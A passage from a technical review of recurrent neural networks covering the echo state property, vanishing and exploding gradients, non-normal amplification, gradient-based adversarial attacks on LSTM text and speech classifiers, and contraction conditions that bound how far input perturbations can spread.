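Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, showed that a spectral radius below 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary for the echo state property, although many users had taken the heuristic for a theorem. Their counterexample to sufficiency is a tanh network of two units with zero input, where W has rows (0, 10) and (−0.012, 1.1). The spectral radius is 0.977, so small deviations from the zero state die out. But the network also has stable resting states at (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438), and which of the three it reaches depends on where it starts. The single unit h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) +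 1) shows that the condition is not necessary. It has a spectral radius of 2 but converges to about 0.995 from every starting point, because the constant input pushes it to where tanh is nearly flat.

Yildiz and colleagues also found a weaker sufficient condition than Jaeger's. The echo state property holds for every input if one can rescale each coordinate of the state by its own positive factor so that the spectral norm of W, in the new coordinates, falls below 1. The rescaling works because tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so its slopes form a diagonal matrix, which commutes with the diagonal scaling matrix. The condition covers every triangular or symmetric matrix with a spectral radius below 1, and every matrix whose spectral radius is below 1 after its entries are replaced by their absolute values. One can therefore construct a suitable W by drawing non-negative weights, scaling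 them to bring the spectral radius below 1, and then flipping any of their signs.

The heuristic works for most large random reservoirs. *Nonlinear system modeling with random matrices* (2012) explains this with random matrix theory, and *The spectral radius remains a valid indicator of the echo state property* supports it with large-scale experiments on networks with zero input and zero bias. Neither result covers networks with trained recurrent weights, because training makes the weights depend on one another. Magri and colleagues still call a spectral radius below 1 sufficient for tanh reservoirs with zero input, the setting of the 2012 counterexample.

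Strong inputs can produce the echo state property even at a large spectral radius, so Yildiz and colleagues proposed a definition that requires the property only with probability 1 under the input distribution. For instance, if the inputs are independent and uniform between −2 and 2, an endless run of zeros has probability zero, so the property can fail for that input without violating the definition. This definition suits forecasting better than security, because an attacker can choose an improbable input.

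### When the Jacobian product must shrink

Jaeger's norm condition concerns the distance between states. Pascanu and colleagues applied the same argument to the gradient, for any activation function with slopes of at most γ in absolute value. For the basic network, the norm of each per-step Jacobian satisfies

‖J_t‖ ≤ ‖diag(φ'(a_t))‖ ‖W‖ ≤ γ‖W‖

If ‖W‖ is below 1/γ, then η = γ‖W‖ is below 1. Multiplying these bounds gives ‖P(T,s)‖ ≤ η^(T−s), so the product vanishes at least exponentially fast. For tanh, γ is 1 and the condition is Jaeger's. For the logistic function, γ is 1/4, so any ‖W‖ below 4 suffices.

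Adding the readout and the local effect of the element bounds the input sensitivity:

‖∂z/∂x_s‖ ≤ γ‖C‖‖U‖ η^(T−s)

The sum of the right-hand side over all elements stays below γ‖C‖‖U‖/(1 − η) for any sequence length, so an attacker who may change every element slightly gains only a limited amount from a longer sequence. Later designers used this bound as a design rule for networks.

The proof also implies that the Jacobian product can grow without limit only if some of its factors have norms above 1, which requires ‖W‖ > 1/γ. This condition does not guarantee growth. In a linear network, where γ = 1, a matrix W with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has norm 2, but W² is zero, so every change disappears after two steps. Saturation can also prevent growth, as in the latching neuron at its attractors.

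The two measures are easy to mix up. In a preprint of February 2013, Pascanu and colleagues stated the condition for nonlinear networks in terms of the largest eigenvalue of W, although their proof uses the norm. The version published later that year uses the largest singular value instead. It keeps the spectral radius for linear networks, where it is correct because the factors are all the same matrix. A spectral radius above 1 is necessary for growth in these networks but may not be enough, since the output may not respond to the direction that grows.

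Later accounts often get these conditions wrong. Liu and colleagues write that the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes in a linear network with a spectral radius below 1, but it must vanish. They give the nonlinear condition correctly. Zucchet and Orvieto make a similar slip in their remark about the spectral radius of the Jacobian, to which the alternating rectifier network is a counterexample.

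Pascanu and colleagues also saw that curing the vanishing gradient has a cost in input sensitivity. A larger Jacobian product makes the error at step t more sensitive to all the inputs leading up to it, including irrelevant ones, which then act as noise until the network learns to ignore them. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. If e_t is the derivative of the error with respect to the state at step t, written as a row, the penalty is the sum over steps of

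(‖e_t J_t‖ / ‖e_t‖ − 1)²

The penalty is zero when the error signal keeps the same norm at every step of backpropagation. In one test, the network had to report the order of two symbols that appeared at the start and in the middle of a long sequence. Ordinary gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, with or without gradient clipping. With both clipping and the penalty, the network succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps, and it also handled sequences twice as long as those in training.

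The penalty constrains the Jacobian only in the direction of the error signal, which is also the direction a gradient attack uses. In a two-class problem with the usual loss, the error gradient and the margin gradient are parallel, so a network that fully satisfied the penalty would respond to an early element about as strongly as to a late one with the same local effect. It would resemble the one-number network with w = 1, where the combined effect of all elements grows in proportion to sequence length. Pascanu and colleagues did not test attacks, but they expected the penalty to make exploding gradients more likely, because it pushes the state away from attractors and towards the boundaries between their basins.

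### Growth before decay

A spectral radius below 1 settles what happens to a linear network in the long run, but sequences are finite. Let B be the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9. The k-th power of B has 0.9^k on the diagonal and

5k × 0.9^(k−1)

in the upper right corner. That entry first grows, because k increases faster than 0.9^(k−1) falls, and peaks at 19.4 for k = 9 and k = 10. A matrix like B is called non-normal, because it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A normal matrix with the same eigenvalues would shrink every vector by 0.9 at every step.

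Suppose that each input element, a single number, is added to the second coordinate of the state, and that the classifier compares the first coordinate with a threshold. The corner entry is then the exact effect of an element k steps before the end:

| Steps before the end | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect with B | 0 | 5 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.015 |
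| Effect with w = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

An attacker who can change only one element does best to change one 9 or 10 steps before the end. With a margin of 1, a change of 0.05 is enough there, while an element 100 steps before the end needs a change of 68, and changing the last element is useless. Testing only the first and last elements of a 100-step sequence would therefore make the classifier look very robust.

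If the attacker may change every element, the effects add up to 500, compared with 10 for the one-number network with w = 0.9, so the required limit on each element falls from 0.1 to 0.002. As in the one-number example, part of this difference comes from holding the margin at 1. For independent random inputs with variance 1, the typical size of the first coordinate is 81. Setting the margin to that size gives a required limit of 0.16, and the same calculation for w = 0.9 gives 0.23. Non-normal growth is therefore most dangerous when the margin cannot grow with the perturbation, or when the disturbance enters where the useful signal does not.

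A tanh network with B as its recurrent matrix has the echo state property for every input, because B is triangular and its spectral radius is below 1. Yet the network can still amplify small changes nearly twentyfold. The rescaling argument explains why. Weighting differences in the second coordinate 27 times as heavily as those in the first gives a distance between states that shrinks at every step. The ordinary distance can still grow temporarily, but by no more than a factor of 27, which is consistent with the growth seen here. Contraction in some norm therefore ensures that a change eventually dies out, but how much the change can grow first depends on how much that norm differs from ordinary length.

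The spectral-radius rule also misses temporary growth when the error is in the weights. Cox (2016), in *Parameter Compression of Recurrent Neural Networks and Degradation of Short-term Memory*, models compression as a small error in the recurrent matrix of a linearised network and recommends a spectral radius of at most 1 to keep the resulting error from blowing up. With a matrix like B, that error could still grow considerably over the first ten steps.

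### Memory through amplification

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky argued in *Memory traces in dynamical systems* (2008) that non-normal networks can use temporary growth for memory. According to Qian and Pehlevan's summary of the result in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (2026), amplifying connections with well-chosen input weights can be optimal for long memory if the aim is a high signal-to-noise ratio, because the network amplifies both signal and noise.

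A chain of N neurons shows the mechanism. The first neuron receives the input, each neuron passes g times its value to the next, and every neuron receives independent noise of variance 1 at each step. After k steps, an input of size 1 has become g^k in neuron k + 1, where the noise variance is 1 + g² + ... + g^(2k). With g = 1, the squared signal divided by the noise variance is 1/(k + 1), or 0.09 after ten steps. With g = 2, the ratio stays above 0.75 until the signal reaches the end of the chain, because the signal has already grown well above the noise added later. For the one-number network with w = 0.9, the ratio after ten steps is only 0.02.

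The sum of these ratios over all delays is exactly 1 for the one-number network, whatever the value of w, and more than 0.75N for the chain with g = 2. All eigenvalues of the chain's matrix are zero, but with ten neurons the norm of its powers reaches 512 after nine steps, then drops to zero at the tenth. The spectral radius therefore does not predict either the memory or the amplification.

Qian and Pehlevan studied what such memory requires when the size of the output is fixed. Their linear, continuous-time network receives a pulse of size z at time 0 and must output z at time τ. Its output at other times is unconstrained. Many networks can do this, so Qian and Pehlevan compared them by the size of their weights, their total activity and their sensitivity to noise in the neurons. Total activity, E_x, is the squared length of the state integrated over time for a pulse of size 1.

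If small weights matter most, the best network has a single persistent direction in which the state stays almost constant. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds the same solution if the recurrent weights are kept stable. If low activity matters most, the best networks resemble an amplifying chain. They keep the signal very small and amplify it just before the readout. No network of N neurons can reduce E_x below τ/N, but a suitable chain can reach about πτ/N.

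Low activity makes the output more sensitive to noise. Let q(t) be the derivative of the output at time τ with respect to the state at time t, which is the readout matrix times the Jacobian product in continuous time. The inner product of q(t) with the state x(t) produced by a unit pulse equals 1 throughout the delay, because multiplying what the network holds by its effect on the output must give the correct answer. The length of q(t) is therefore at least 1 divided by the length of x(t), so a network that holds its memory at a hundredth of the size must be at least a hundred times as sensitive to disturbances of its state. If E_q is the squared length of q summed over time, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

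E_x E_q ≥ τ²

Noise of strength σ² in every neuron adds σ² times the sum of ‖q‖² over the delay to the output variance. For τ = 10, the output variance is 10σ² for the persistent solution and at least 318σ² for a chain of 100 neurons with E_x = πτ/N ≈ 0.31.

The exact bound holds only for linear networks, but Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off in tanh networks that had to remember either +1 or −1. When training favored small weights most, the networks stored the sign in stable resting states. When training favored low activity strongly enough, a precisely timed burst of activity replaced those states. Noise then caused larger errors. Across the networks, the summed squared sensitivity was roughly inversely proportional to activity.

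This trade-off concerns disturbances of the neurons. An attacker who can change only the input faces a different trade-off. The task requires the remembered pulse to have an effect of 1 on the final output, so solutions differ only in their response to later inputs. In the persistent network, an extra pulse at any time during the delay changes the final output as much as the original pulse. In Qian and Pehlevan's chain, with the input entering at the far end, a pulse halfway through the delay has 0.29 times the effect of the original with 10 neurons and about 0.0001 times with 50. So the chain most vulnerable to noise in its neurons is the hardest to disturb through later inputs.

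A network's most sensitive directions may also be hard to see in its activity. In a final experiment, Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce a one-dimensional summary of recordings from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember whether to respond left or right. They pushed each trained network's state in directions that carried little of its activity and lay outside those that encoded the task. The more the training favoured low activity, the more often these pushes flipped the response.

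## 2016 to 2020: using the input Jacobian to attack sequence classifiers

Norm conditions limit how far a small change in the input can spread. From 2016, researchers computed the same derivatives to find small input changes that make a trained classifier fail.

### Replacing words in film reviews

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The network represented each word by an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers, and averaged the LSTM's outputs over all steps to make its prediction. They unfolded the network and computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every embedding.

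Moving a word's vector a short way along this derivative usually produces a vector that represents none of the 10,000 words in the dictionary. The attack therefore uses only the signs of the derivative. For a word x_s in the review, the attacker subtracts each dictionary word z from x_s and compares the signs of the 128 coordinates with those of the derivative of the current class's score. The attacker then replaces x_s with the z whose signs agree best. Moving from x_s to z goes against the derivative in most coordinates, which should lower the score. The attacker repeats this with further words until the predicted class changes. For example, replacing "I" with "Excellent" changed the predicted class of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

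Papernot and colleagues changed the predicted class of all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words. The procedure stops only when the class changes, so the number of replaced words is more informative than the success rate. The classifier had also largely memorised these reviews, labelling 100% of them correctly but only 78.21% of the 500 test reviews, so the figure of 9.18 may not hold for new text. In image networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found much larger input gradients on test data than on training data, which would make new inputs easier to attack.

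The averaging step, called mean pooling, also limits what the result says about long sequences. For the basic network, mean pooling changes the input sensitivity to

∂z/∂x_s = (1/T) C [P(s,s) + P(s+1,s) + ... + P(T,s)] diag(φ'(a_s)) U

P(s,s) is the identity matrix, so every word has one path to the output that passes through no per-step Jacobian at all. The table shows the effect of pooling on the one-number network with w = 0.9 and 71 steps:

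| | Prediction from the last state | Prediction from the average state |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first element | 0.0006 | 0.14 |
| Effect of the middle element | 0.025 | 0.14 |
| Effect of the last element | 1 | 0.014 |
| Sum of all 71 effects | 10 | 8.7 |

Pooling hardly changes the total effect but spreads it over the whole sequence, and the first element now has ten times the effect of the last.

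Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, measured the difference pooling makes on longer film reviews. They used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text once in each direction and combines the two final states, so the words in the middle are furthest from the output. Without pooling, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state had fallen to about 10^−6 in the middle of a review after training on 500 reviews. With any of the pooling methods, it was nearly the same at every position. The unpooled network's gradient recovered with further training. But with only 1,000 training reviews, the network reached 95% training accuracy while the gradient in the middle of a review was still about 0.005 times the gradient at the end.

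Papernot and colleagues also attacked a network that outputs a sequence, but its inputs had only ten steps, and each output depended mainly on an input one or two steps earlier. So neither of their experiments tested an attack through a long Jacobian product.

### Attacking speech through a substitute network

Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, did encounter a long Jacobian product when they attacked classifiers that judge how someone speaks rather than what they say. Each recording lasted 6 seconds and had 96,000 samples. The classifier divided it into 150 frames of 40 milliseconds, processed each frame with the same convolutional layers, and passed the results to an LSTM that made one prediction at the end.

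In the trained network, the derivative of the loss with respect to the first 60,000 samples, or about 94 frames, was close to zero. Going backward from the end of the input, the derivative therefore faded within about 56 steps. An LSTM does not have to forget this fast, since with forget gates of 0.99, 57% of a change would remain on the direct path after 56 steps.

Gong and Poellabauer therefore computed the attack on a substitute network, which kept the layers for single frames but replaced the LSTM with convolutional layers that receive all frames together. They used the fast gradient sign method, which adds ε to each sample if the derivative of the loss with respect to that sample is positive and subtracts ε if it is negative. They applied the method twice to recordings whose sample values ranged from 0 to 1, then gave the altered recordings to both the substitute and the LSTM network.

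| Task | ε | Error rate of the substitute | Error rate of the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female speaker | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% |
| Sad or angry speech | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% |
| Which of four speakers | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50% on the first two tasks and 75% on the third. Ten listeners recognised the emotion in all the altered recordings they heard and the speaker's gender in 98% of them.

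The attack clearly transferred to the LSTM, but whether it needed the substitute is less clear. Gong and Poellabauer did not report an attack computed from the LSTM's own gradient, or error rates for random noise of the same size. The sign method changes every sample by the full ε, however small the derivative, as long as the computed sign is correct. A tiny derivative means only that changing the early samples has almost no first-order effect. The perturbation also covered the whole recording, so changes to the last 36,000 samples may have caused all of the LSTM's additional errors.

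They call the vanishing gradient an inherent problem of recurrent networks and offer a proof for the basic tanh network. They argue that every per-step Jacobian has norm at most 1 because the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so the product must approach zero as the number of steps grows. But the per-step Jacobian is diag(φ'(a_t)) W, and their bound omits W. In the network h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + x_t), for example, every factor is almost 2 while the state is near zero. Even if the bound were correct, the product would not have to vanish. In h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + x_t) with all inputs zero, every factor is exactly 1, and so is the product. Decay requires a stronger condition, such as Pascanu and colleagues' condition that γ‖W‖ is below 1. The fading gradient in the speech experiment is therefore a property of those trained LSTMs, and other recurrent networks may not share it.

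### Two causes of a small gradient

A near-zero derivative can mean that an element has almost no effect on the output, or that only tiny changes to it have no effect while larger ones do. For example, suppose the first element of a 20-step sequence is 0.5 and the rest are zero. In the linear network h_t = 0.5h_(t-1) + x_t, the derivative of the final state with respect to the first element is 2 × 10^−6, and changing that element to −0.5 moves the final state by the same amount. In the latching neuron with w = 2, the derivative is even smaller, but the same change reverses the stored bit.

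*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often this difference had misled designers of defences for image classifiers. In the paper's terms, a defence has obfuscated gradients if its design leaves an attacker without useful derivatives. Such a defence can resist gradient attacks even though adversarial perturbations still exist. Seven of the nine defences examined, all from one 2018 conference, relied on this effect, and the paper's attacks defeated six completely and one partially.

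One of the seven, PixelDefend, resembles a recurrent network because it uses a generative model to clean an image step by step before classification. When unrolled, this process is a very deep computation with vanishing gradients, which is partly why its designers dismissed gradient-based attacks through it. They reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% by running the cleaning process as usual but replacing it with a simpler approximation when computing derivatives. An attacker could treat a saturated recurrent network similarly, running the real network forward but using larger slopes when computing derivatives.

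Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient attack makes a network look more robust than it is. One is that random sampling finds adversarial perturbations where the gradient attack finds none. Another is that an attack that can make changes of any size succeeds less than 100% of the time. This second sign is less reliable when the attacker controls only part of a sequence. An attacker who can change every element without limit can always substitute a sequence from another class, so failure means that the attack is weak. But an attack limited to the first 50 elements may fail because those elements don't affect the classification.

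A finite-change test can tell the two causes apart:

1. Choose a block of positions and decide which changes the attacker may make there, such as any values up to a given size or any words in the dictionary.
2. Keep the rest of the sequence fixed. Fill the block with permitted content from sequences of another class, with random permitted content, and with the results of a search that uses no gradients.
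3. Record the largest fall in the margin and compare it with the fall that the gradient predicts.
4. Repeat this for blocks at other distances from the end.

If the margin falls far more than predicted, the gradient is misleading. If the margin hardly moves, the output probably doesn't depend on the block, although a better search might still find a change that works.

Ismail and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on an LSTM that identified which task a person was performing from a series of brain scans. When they removed the 10% of input features with the largest gradients, accuracy fell by 2%. When they instead chose the features using the gradients of a modified LSTM, in which every input has a direct path to the final output, the original LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The original LSTM therefore relied on features that ranked too low when ordered by its own gradients.

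In the original LSTM, more than 70% of the features with the largest gradients came from a rest period after the task, which contained no useful information about the task. These gradients would mislead someone trying to explain the prediction, but they may still be useful to an attacker, because a network can react to changes in uninformative parts of its input.

Finite changes to the input can also show which information a network retains. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, altered the earlier text given to an LSTM language model, which predicts the next word. Removing everything more than 150 to 250 words back, depending on the dataset, raised the model's perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error, by only about 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 positions back had almost no effect, but replacing them with random words made the predictions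 worse. The model thus retained roughly which distant words had occurred, but not their order. An attacker would probably achieve little by only rearranging distant words, but might succeed by replacing them. These results are averages over ordinary text, however, and a carefully chosen change could have a larger effect.

Maini and colleagues tested classifiers by adding random Wikipedia sentences to film reviews. As expected from its gradients, the bidirectional LSTM without pooling did worst when the added sentences surrounded the review, moving it away from both ends of the input. Mean pooling did not solve the problem, perhaps because the added text makes up much of the average. Networks that took the maximum of each coordinate over time, or that learned how much weight to give each step, did much better. Researchers have since run similar corruption tests on state-space models.

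### More elements to change

Early elements with little individual effect can still matter if the attacker may change all of them. Gong and Poellabauer illustrate this with a single neuron that computes a weighted sum of n samples. If the attacker changes every sample by ε and chooses each sign to match the weight, the sum changes by

ε(|w_1| + ... + |w_n|) = εmn

where m is the average size of the weights. They conclude that the effect grows in proportion to n, so that long recordings are especially vulnerable.

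This holds only if m stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation gives neurons with more inputs smaller weights, to keep their typical activation constant. The average weight then shrinks as 1/√n, so the effect grows as √n. Raising the sampling rate from 16,000 to 44,100 samples per second would multiply the effect by about 1.7 rather than 2.8.

The same scaling underlies their square-root law for deep networks at initialisation, which says that the l1 norm of the input gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates) grows with the square root of the input dimension. To test trained networks, they enlarged images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which added no information. The norm still grew roughly as the square root of the input dimension, although accuracy stayed the same. Training on adversarial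 examples weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

The proof assumes independent weights in different layers, whereas a recurrent network uses the same W at every step. The usual initialisation also scales U according to the size of one input element, regardless of sequence length. Length therefore matters mainly through the Jacobian product. In the one-number network with random inputs and w = 1, overcoming a typical margin requires changing each element by about 1/√T, so the square-root law also happens to hold for length. With w = 0.9, the required change eventually stops shrinking, and further steps do not make the attack easier.

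Mean pooling divides each element's direct contribution by the sequence length T. If the evidence for a class is spread evenly through a review, an attacker should have to replace roughly the same share of the words in long and short reviews. Papernot and colleagues replaced 13% of the words on average, but they did not report how this share varied with length.

### Computing the attack one step at a time

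Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin designed the attack in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* for live signals such as speech. They treat the perturbation as a control signal that steers the hidden state. They choose a function V of the state that is small when the network is on course for the correct class. The attack then changes each element by

δ_t = α sign((∂V/∂h_t)(∂h_t/∂x_t))

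where α is the permitted size. This raises V as much as possible in the current step, to first order. The formula contains no Jacobian product, so the derivative cannot vanish over time, but the network may still forget the resulting push before it makes its prediction.

Choosing changes by their immediate effect can miss delayed effects. In the network with matrix B from the previous section, an input element enters the second coordinate and the classifier uses the first. If V depends only on the first coordinate, the formula gives zero at every step, even though an element can have an effect of 19.4 nine steps later.

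A second version of the attack avoids this problem. It runs an unperturbed copy of the network alongside the attacked one and pushes their states apart. This requires a small initial difference between the states. In the network with matrix B, the attack would keep pushing in the same direction, so the effects would add up. But if the initial difference pointed towards the correct class, the attack could just as well push the state further into it.

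Deka and colleagues also give conditions under which a perturbation that drives the states steadily apart must exist. Roughly, the network has to enlarge every difference between two states, even without further perturbation. For a tanh network, their sufficient condition amounts to

W_ii > cosh²(a_i) + Σ_(j≠i) |W_ij|

for every unit i and every state with coordinates between −1 and 1, where a_i is the sum inside tanh. With a single unit, this means that the per-step Jacobian always exceeds 1.

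No tanh network can satisfy this condition everywhere in its state space. Consider two states, one in which every coordinate has the sign of the corresponding weight in row i, and one in which every coordinate has the opposite sign. One of these states makes |a_i| at least as large as W_ii. But cosh²(a_i) is at least 1 + a_i², which is always greater than |a_i|, so the inequality fails. It fails because the states stay between −1 and 1 and cannot keep moving apart. The condition can hold in part of the state space, such as near the threshold of a latching neuron, and there it correctly predicts that differences grow. Even there, the theorem guarantees only a growing difference between states, which may not change the predicted class.

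The attack worked well in experiments. A tanh network that read images of handwritten digits one row at a time classified 96% correctly. Changes of at most 0.05 per pixel reduced this to 61%, and changes of at most 0.1 reduced it to 30%. A gated recurrent unit classified motion-sensor data into six activities. The attack changed its prediction for every tested sequence of sitting or standing, but for only 21% of the sequences of lying down. Vulnerability thus varied widely between classes within one network, at the same sequence length.

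### Later attacks on text and speech

*HotFlip* (2017), by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one character in a text with another. It represents each character by a vector with a 1 in that character's position and zeros elsewhere. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b is the gradient's component for b minus its component for a. As *White-to-Black* (2019) explains, one forward and one backward pass are enough to find the replacement with the largest estimated effect. Unlike the sign rule of 2016, this estimate also identifies the most promising position in the text to change. To combine replacements that work well together, *HotFlip* uses a beam search, which keeps several of the best partial solutions at each stage.

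The estimate is still linear, although replacing a character is a discrete change. It can therefore rank an early character too low if the gradient has vanished but replacing that character would change the prediction. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) also notes that HotFlip found few successful attacks with only one or two replacements under strict constraints.

Other researchers removed the need for access to the gradient. *White-to-Black* trains a separate model on examples generated by HotFlip to choose replacements without the target's gradient. According to the survey, it produced attacks ten times faster than HotFlip. Alzantot and colleagues used a gradient-free search, which also suits attackers who can only query a classifier.

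Attackers also had to keep the text readable. Deka and colleagues considered only 20 replacements for each word, which they chose by using the language model GPT-2 to find words that fit the preceding four. The results could still be odd, such as a film described as "a massive example of fine storytelling". Their attack went through each review once, in order, whereas the 2016 attack kept replacing words until the class changed. Some other attacks misspell words so that the classifier treats them as unknown. The attacker then only has to choose which words to misspell, but a spellchecker can easily detect the changes.

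Many early attacks on speech models altered acoustic features and then had to rebuild the sound from them. In Gong and Poellabauer's listening test, people judged only 6% of such rebuilt recordings to be natural, even before any adversarial change, but they judged all the recordings to be natural when the attack had altered the waveform directly. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner and two other groups published attacks that make speech recognisers produce a transcript the attacker chooses. A recogniser usually produces output throughout the recording, so most frames can influence a nearby output, and the attack depends less on a Jacobian product that spans the whole sequence.

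## 2016 to 2026: networks built so that perturbations cannot grow

The attacks in the previous section targeted networks trained with no limit on the Jacobian product. From 2016, other researchers restricted the recurrent weights to keep this product from growing, at first to make training on long sequences easier and later also to make networks resistant to altered inputs.

### Orthogonal matrices

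An orthogonal matrix is a real square matrix that preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. A unitary matrix is the complex equivalent. In *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Erichson, Azencot and colleagues credit Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio with showing in 2016 that a unitary recurrent matrix alleviates vanishing and exploding gradients.

In a linear network the Jacobian product is W^(T−s), which is orthogonal if W is. A change δ to x_s then shifts the final state by exactly ‖Uδ‖, whether s is the first step or the last. If an attacker may change every element by up to ε, the T shifts can add up to as much as T‖U‖ε.

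Input elements can affect the scores less evenly than they affect the state. Suppose W rotates a two-coordinate state by an angle θ at each step, and each input element is a number added to the first coordinate. If the classifier also reads the first coordinate, an element k steps before the end has an effect of cos(kθ). Some elements then have almost no effect on the score, although they change the state as much as the others do. An attacker who chooses the sign of every change can still produce a total effect of about 0.64T over T steps for most angles, or 64 over 100 steps.

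With tanh, each per-step Jacobian is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by slopes of at most 1, so a change to the network's state cannot grow but can still shrink toward zero over time.

The constraint also limits what the network can compute. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, cite a 2017 finding by Vorontsov and colleagues that a norm of exactly 1 reduced performance on several tasks. Vorontsov and colleagues therefore let the norm vary slightly around 1. Even a small deviation matters over long sequences, because after 784 steps a factor of 1.01 per step compounds to about 2,400 and a factor of 0.99 to about 0.0004. In 2019 Kerg and colleagues kept all eigenvalues at size 1 but allowed non-normal matrices, which no longer guarantees that vectors keep their length. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but the upper right entry of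 its k-th power is 5k.

### Contraction and its bound

Contraction is a stricter requirement. Let F(h, x) be the update that produces the next state. It contracts with factor λ < 1 if, for all states h and h′ and every input element x,

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

Miller and Hardt call such a network stable. For tanh networks it is enough that ‖W‖ ≤ λ, which is Jaeger's condition of 2001.

Suppose now that an attacker adds δ_t to each element, and let h′_t be the states that result. Let L be the largest factor by which a change to an element can move the next state, which is at most ‖U‖ for a tanh network. The distance between h_t and h′_t has two sources, the new change and what remains of the old distance:

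‖h′_t − h_t‖ ≤ L‖δ_t‖ + λ‖h′_(t-1) − h_(t-1)‖

Both sequences start from the same state, so applying this inequality T times gives

‖h′_T − h_T‖ ≤ L Σ λ^(T−s) ‖δ_s‖

If no change is larger than ε, the right-hand side is less than Lε/(1 − λ) for every sequence length.

The linear estimates of earlier sections hold only for small changes, but this bound holds for changes of any size. It also yields a certified radius, a perturbation size below which a proof shows that the class cannot change. The margin changes by at most √2‖C‖ times the distance between the final states, so the class stays the same if

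ε < m(1 − λ) / (√2 L‖C‖)

Multiplying C by ten leaves this radius unchanged, because the margin m grows by the same factor.

Contraction may hold only in a norm other than ordinary length. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, allow for this by requiring only that two states with the same input be at most Kλ^t times their original distance apart after t steps, where K is a constant. This constant also multiplies the bound on the final state. Weaker kinds of stability give no such bound. For example, a tanh network always has a bounded state but can be chaotic. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, note that even if all states eventually converge, the distance between two of them can become arbitrarily large before it shrinks.

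### The price in memory

The factor λ that limits an attacker also limits memory. With λ = 0.9, the bound on an input element's effect on the state falls to 1% of its original value after 44 steps, and the summed gain of all elements is at most 10 times L. With λ = 0.99, these figures rise to 458 steps and 100 times L. For λ close to 1, the number of steps is about 4.6 times the maximum gain in units of L, so the two grow in proportion. To keep the bound at 1% or more over the 784 pixels of a small image, a designer must set λ to at least 0.994, which allows a gain of about 170 times L.

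These figures are upper limits, and a contracting network can retain information about an old element without reaching them. For example, suppose each neuron in a chain of 45 passes 0.9 of its value to the next, and the classifier reads only the last neuron, multiplied by 100. The output then changes by about 1 for each unit change in the element 44 steps before the end and does not depend on any other element, so the summed gain is about 1, compared with a bound of 1,000.

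The chain avoids the trade-off because it uses only one position. If the output must respond at a rate of at least g to each of T numbers, an attacker who can change all of them has a first-order gain of at least gT, whatever the network's design. A contracting network avoids this growth with length only by responding less and less to older elements.

### What stable networks lose

Miller and Hardt proved that a contracting network is almost equivalent to one that reads only the last k elements. Let B be the largest size of an input element, and let the state stay at zero when the input is zero. The state then never exceeds LB/(1 − λ) in length. If the network restarts from zero k steps before the end, the error this causes shrinks by λ at each remaining step. The final states therefore differ by at most ε if

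k ≥ log(LB / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

With LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last 66 elements are enough for λ = 0.9, and the last 917 for λ = 0.99.

The same argument limits an attacker who controls only the elements before the last k. Replacing them with other values of size at most B moves the final state by at most 2ε, a bound that does not hold for the latching neuron of 1994.

A second theorem extends the equivalence to training. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, gradient descent finds almost the same weights for the full network as for the truncated one. In tests with a constant learning rate or one that fell as 1/√t, some stable networks violated the theorem's bound.

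To measure how much enforcing stability hurts performance, Miller and Hardt trained networks without constraints, then retrained them with the same settings but corrected the weights after every update. For the basic network, they reduced any singular value of W that had reached 1. For the LSTM, they scaled down the rows of the weight matrices to meet a strict sufficient condition for stability. If forget gates can reach 0.9, the absolute weights in each row must sum to less than 0.1 in W_i and W_o, at most 0.025 in W_v and less than 0.01 in W_f. The previous output then has very little influence on the gates or the candidate.

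| Task and measure | Basic network, free | Basic network, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next notes in Bach chorales (loss, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in airline queries (F1, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting the next word (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
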